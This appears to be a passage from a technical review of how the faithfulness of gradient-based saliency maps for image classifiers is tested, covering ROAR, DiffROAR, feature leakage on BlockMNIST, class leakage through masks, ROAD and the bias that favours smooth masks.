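On ImageNet with 90% masked, the accuracies were 63.5% for the random ranking, 66.8% for vanilla gradients, 70.4% for guided backpropagation, 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad. The group concluded that vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than a random guess, that SmoothGrad is often worse than the single gradient, and that only the squared and variance versions clearly beat chance. (Guided backpropagation did beat the random ranking at the 10% level on all three datasets, but by less than two points.)

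The first conclusion is weaker evidence about the assumption than it seems, because the group ranked vanilla gradients by their signed values. Masking the "top" 90% left the 10% of pixels with the most negative derivatives. If positive and negative derivatives are about equally common, those pixels are all among the largest fifth by absolute value. Accuracy stayed high, as it should if large derivatives of either sign mark useful pixels.

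The keeping test supports the same conclusion. On Food 101, models retrained on only the most positive tenth of the pixels in a vanilla gradient map reached 78.8% accuracy, and those retrained on the most negative tenth reached 78.4%. Both were about ten points above the accuracy with a random tenth. For SmoothGrad, keeping the pixels at either end of the ranking preserved almost the full accuracy. Hooker and colleagues gave the keeping test little weight because it separated the methods less clearly, but it ranks SmoothGrad above SmoothGrad-Squared.

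When the group squared the vanilla gradients, which ranks pixels by absolute value, the maps did slightly better than random. This directly tests the assumption that large gradients mark useful pixels, and supports it only weakly. Squaring also lowered the accuracy for guided backpropagation by 8.4 points with 90% of pixels masked. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* gives another reason to distrust signed rankings of averaged gradients. As the noise level changes, a pixel's average gradient can pass through zero, which puts the pixel in the middle of the ranking no matter how strongly the output responds to it.

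Squaring alone doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. The group noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, but left the explanation to future work.

### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption more directly. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the predicted logit's gradient, then trained one new network on images with only the top k% of pixels kept and another on images with only the bottom k% kept. Their score is the difference:

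DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with top k% kept − accuracy with bottom k% kept

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. The ROAR table contains both terms for k = 10%, since masking the top 90% is the same as keeping the bottom 10%. On Food 101, SmoothGrad-Squared would score about 65 points and the signed vanilla gradient less than one.

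Shah and colleagues ran the test on four datasets, including ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | No better than random at most levels | Positive |
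| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below about k = 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative below about k = 40% | Positive |

For three other convolutional networks, the scores at k = 20% were about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. Training against larger attacks raised the scores further. Gradients of the loss gave the same pattern as gradients of the logit. But without retraining, the results differed between types of network, and even the ordinary two-hidden-layer networks seemed to satisfy the assumption.

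The assumption therefore fails for some ordinary networks and holds reasonably well for adversarially trained ones. But this test trains a new network to do the classifying, so a high score shows only that the marked pixels are informative about the label, not that the adversarially trained network relied on them. Students in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* gave higher ratings to the maps of adversarially trained networks, but this doesn't settle the question, because a viewer can't see which pixels a network relied on.

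### Feature leakage

Nobody knows which pixels in a real photograph are useful for classifying it, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the useful pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in a random half of the images.

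Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blacking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they evidently didn't rely on it. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both the pattern and the digit. When the digit was on top in every image, the maps highlighted only the digit.

The gradient marks where the signal lies in other images as well as in the image being explained, which the researchers call feature leakage. Maps from SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also showed this leakage. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

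A leaking gradient can be a correct measure of sensitivity. Drawing strokes of a digit over the square pattern could well change the score, because the network has learned to look for digits there. The error is to treat the highlighted pattern as evidence, as with the flowers in front of the rooster. Shah and colleagues agree that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people usually consult a map to find the evidence in the image they are looking at.

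They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input has d blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the label's signal, and every other block contains only slight noise. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLUs, trained by gradient descent. An earlier result shows that if such training converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes. For this dataset, a largest-margin classifier exists whose gradient has the same non-zero length in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. Its gradient is therefore as large in the other first-half blocks as in the one that contains the signal. The theorem doesn't establish that every largest-margin classifier leaks, but ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units leaked in the group's experiment.

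In that experiment, each of the ten blocks was a single number and there was no noise, so an input is 1 or −1 at one of the first five positions and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. But an attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can turn a sum of 1 into 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. A network can instead apply ReLU(t − 0.35) − ReLU(−t − 0.35) to each number t before adding. Changes of up to 0.35 at the empty positions then have no effect, and the attacker can only lower the output from 0.65 to 0.30. The gradient of this network's output is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. In the experiment, adversarial training at this strength produced maps that singled out the signal.

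Misleading gradients might also come from randomness left over from the starting weights. On the four image datasets, Shah and colleagues found that gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them. This makes it unlikely that the original gradients simply persist, but leftover first-layer weights could still contribute if training combines them in new ways.

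### A different model, and redundant pixels

BlockMNIST provides the stronger evidence because it needs no retraining. ROAR and DiffROAR both score one network's map by the accuracy of another network trained on masked images. Suppose a network diagnoses chest X-rays from the hospital's tag, and a map correctly marks the tag. Masking the tag forces the new network to learn from the lungs. If it succeeds, accuracy hardly falls, and the test gives a correct map a poor score.

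Hooker and colleagues reply that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Both tests assume that the retrained network learns features similar to the original's. Shah and colleagues name this assumption as the tests' main limitation, though they cite evidence that networks with the same architecture learn similar features from one run to the next. That evidence gives the assumption only limited support, because masking changes which features the network can learn.

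Redundancy causes a related problem, because accuracy may not fall until all the pixels that carry the same information are gone. ROAR tests several masking levels to look for a sudden drop. That doesn't help in the extreme case that Shah and colleagues describe, in which every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so no ranking is better than any other. Photographs are also highly redundant, since a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.5% accuracy.

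### When the mask gives away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a more serious flaw. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so masking the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can classify the image from the hole's position. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

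The group separated the two sources of information with an identity. Let X′ be the masked image, M the mask, C the class, and I the information that one quantity gives about another:

I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the image, as it is with a constant fill colour. In the left-or-right task, with equally common classes, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits.

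The group measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one method, Integrated Gradients averaged with SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The leak may also explain some of SmoothGrad's strange results on Food 101, where the pixels at either end of the ranking preserved nearly all the accuracy.

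Their remedy fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, 1/6 for each of the four adjacent ones and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. This makes the mask hard to detect. With a constant fill, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight methods, with a correlation of −0.01. The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61. With the constant fill, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four variants when the most important pixels were removed first and the best when the least important were. With the new fill, it was the best in both orders.

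With the new fill, rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. The group therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time per method from 3,903 seconds to 33, and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that ROAD's results still vary with the model, the dataset and the amount of training.

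Other tests hide pixels or text in ways that can't depend on the class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) trains networks with masks chosen independently of the image and its label. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes language models on randomly masked text and found gradient explanations more faithful than a version of ROAR did, perhaps partly because the masks no longer leaked the label. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024) studies explanations that encode the label in their choice of features, and reports that ROAR doesn't rank them below explanations that don't.

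Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, added increasing amounts of noise to a set of maps, so that the correct ranking was known, and checked which test recovered it. When the tests removed the most important pixels first, a correlation of −1 meant that a test had recovered the ranking perfectly. For SmoothGrad-Squared maps, ROAR scored −0.66 on CIFAR-100 and −0.83 on Tiny ImageNet. For Grad-CAM maps it scored 0.99 and 0.63, so on CIFAR-100 it ranked the noisiest maps as the best. Their own method, which fine-tunes one network on random masks and uses it for every map, scored −1.00 in three of the four cases and −0.60 for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. ROAR ranked the maps correctly when the least important pixels were removed first.

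### Blurry masks score better

Song, Cha and Seo's *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026) identifies a bias that remains in ROAD and stems from the shape of the masked region. In photographs of 200 bird species, they masked either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained and compared the two.

| Share masked | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
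|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better under ROAR than the scattered pixels, even though neither mask uses the network or the content of the photograph. This is because removing scattered pixels leaves enough neighbours to reconstruct them, while removing a solid block does not.

The same bias affects real maps. The researchers blurred maps from several methods, a step that can't add information about the network. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times. Without added blur, mask smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and masking level.

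They also prove, with a small example, that a map can score better while containing less information about the model. Each input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the first. The original map marks the flip a model relies on, and half of the models rely on the second. For those models, masking the marked flip leaves the first one visible. If the map is processed so that it always marks the first flip, masking always removes the information about the label. The processed map therefore scores better, even though it contains no information about the model.

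This changes how to interpret ROAR's most favourable result. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so their masks are closer to a block than to scattered pixels. A random ranking of single pixels is too weak a baseline for them, and much of their large lead over it may come from the shape of the masks. DiffROAR hides the same number of pixels in both of its conditions, but the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels can still form different shapes. Shah and colleagues found that filling the holes with noise instead of zeros made no difference on CIFAR-10, which addresses the colour of the holes but not their shape.

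Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks with every score. A stricter control would mask each image with the map of another image, picked at random from the whole dataset. These masks have the same smoothness and typical shapes but contain no information about the masked image's class, so any further drop in accuracy with an image's own map must come from the location of that map's high values.
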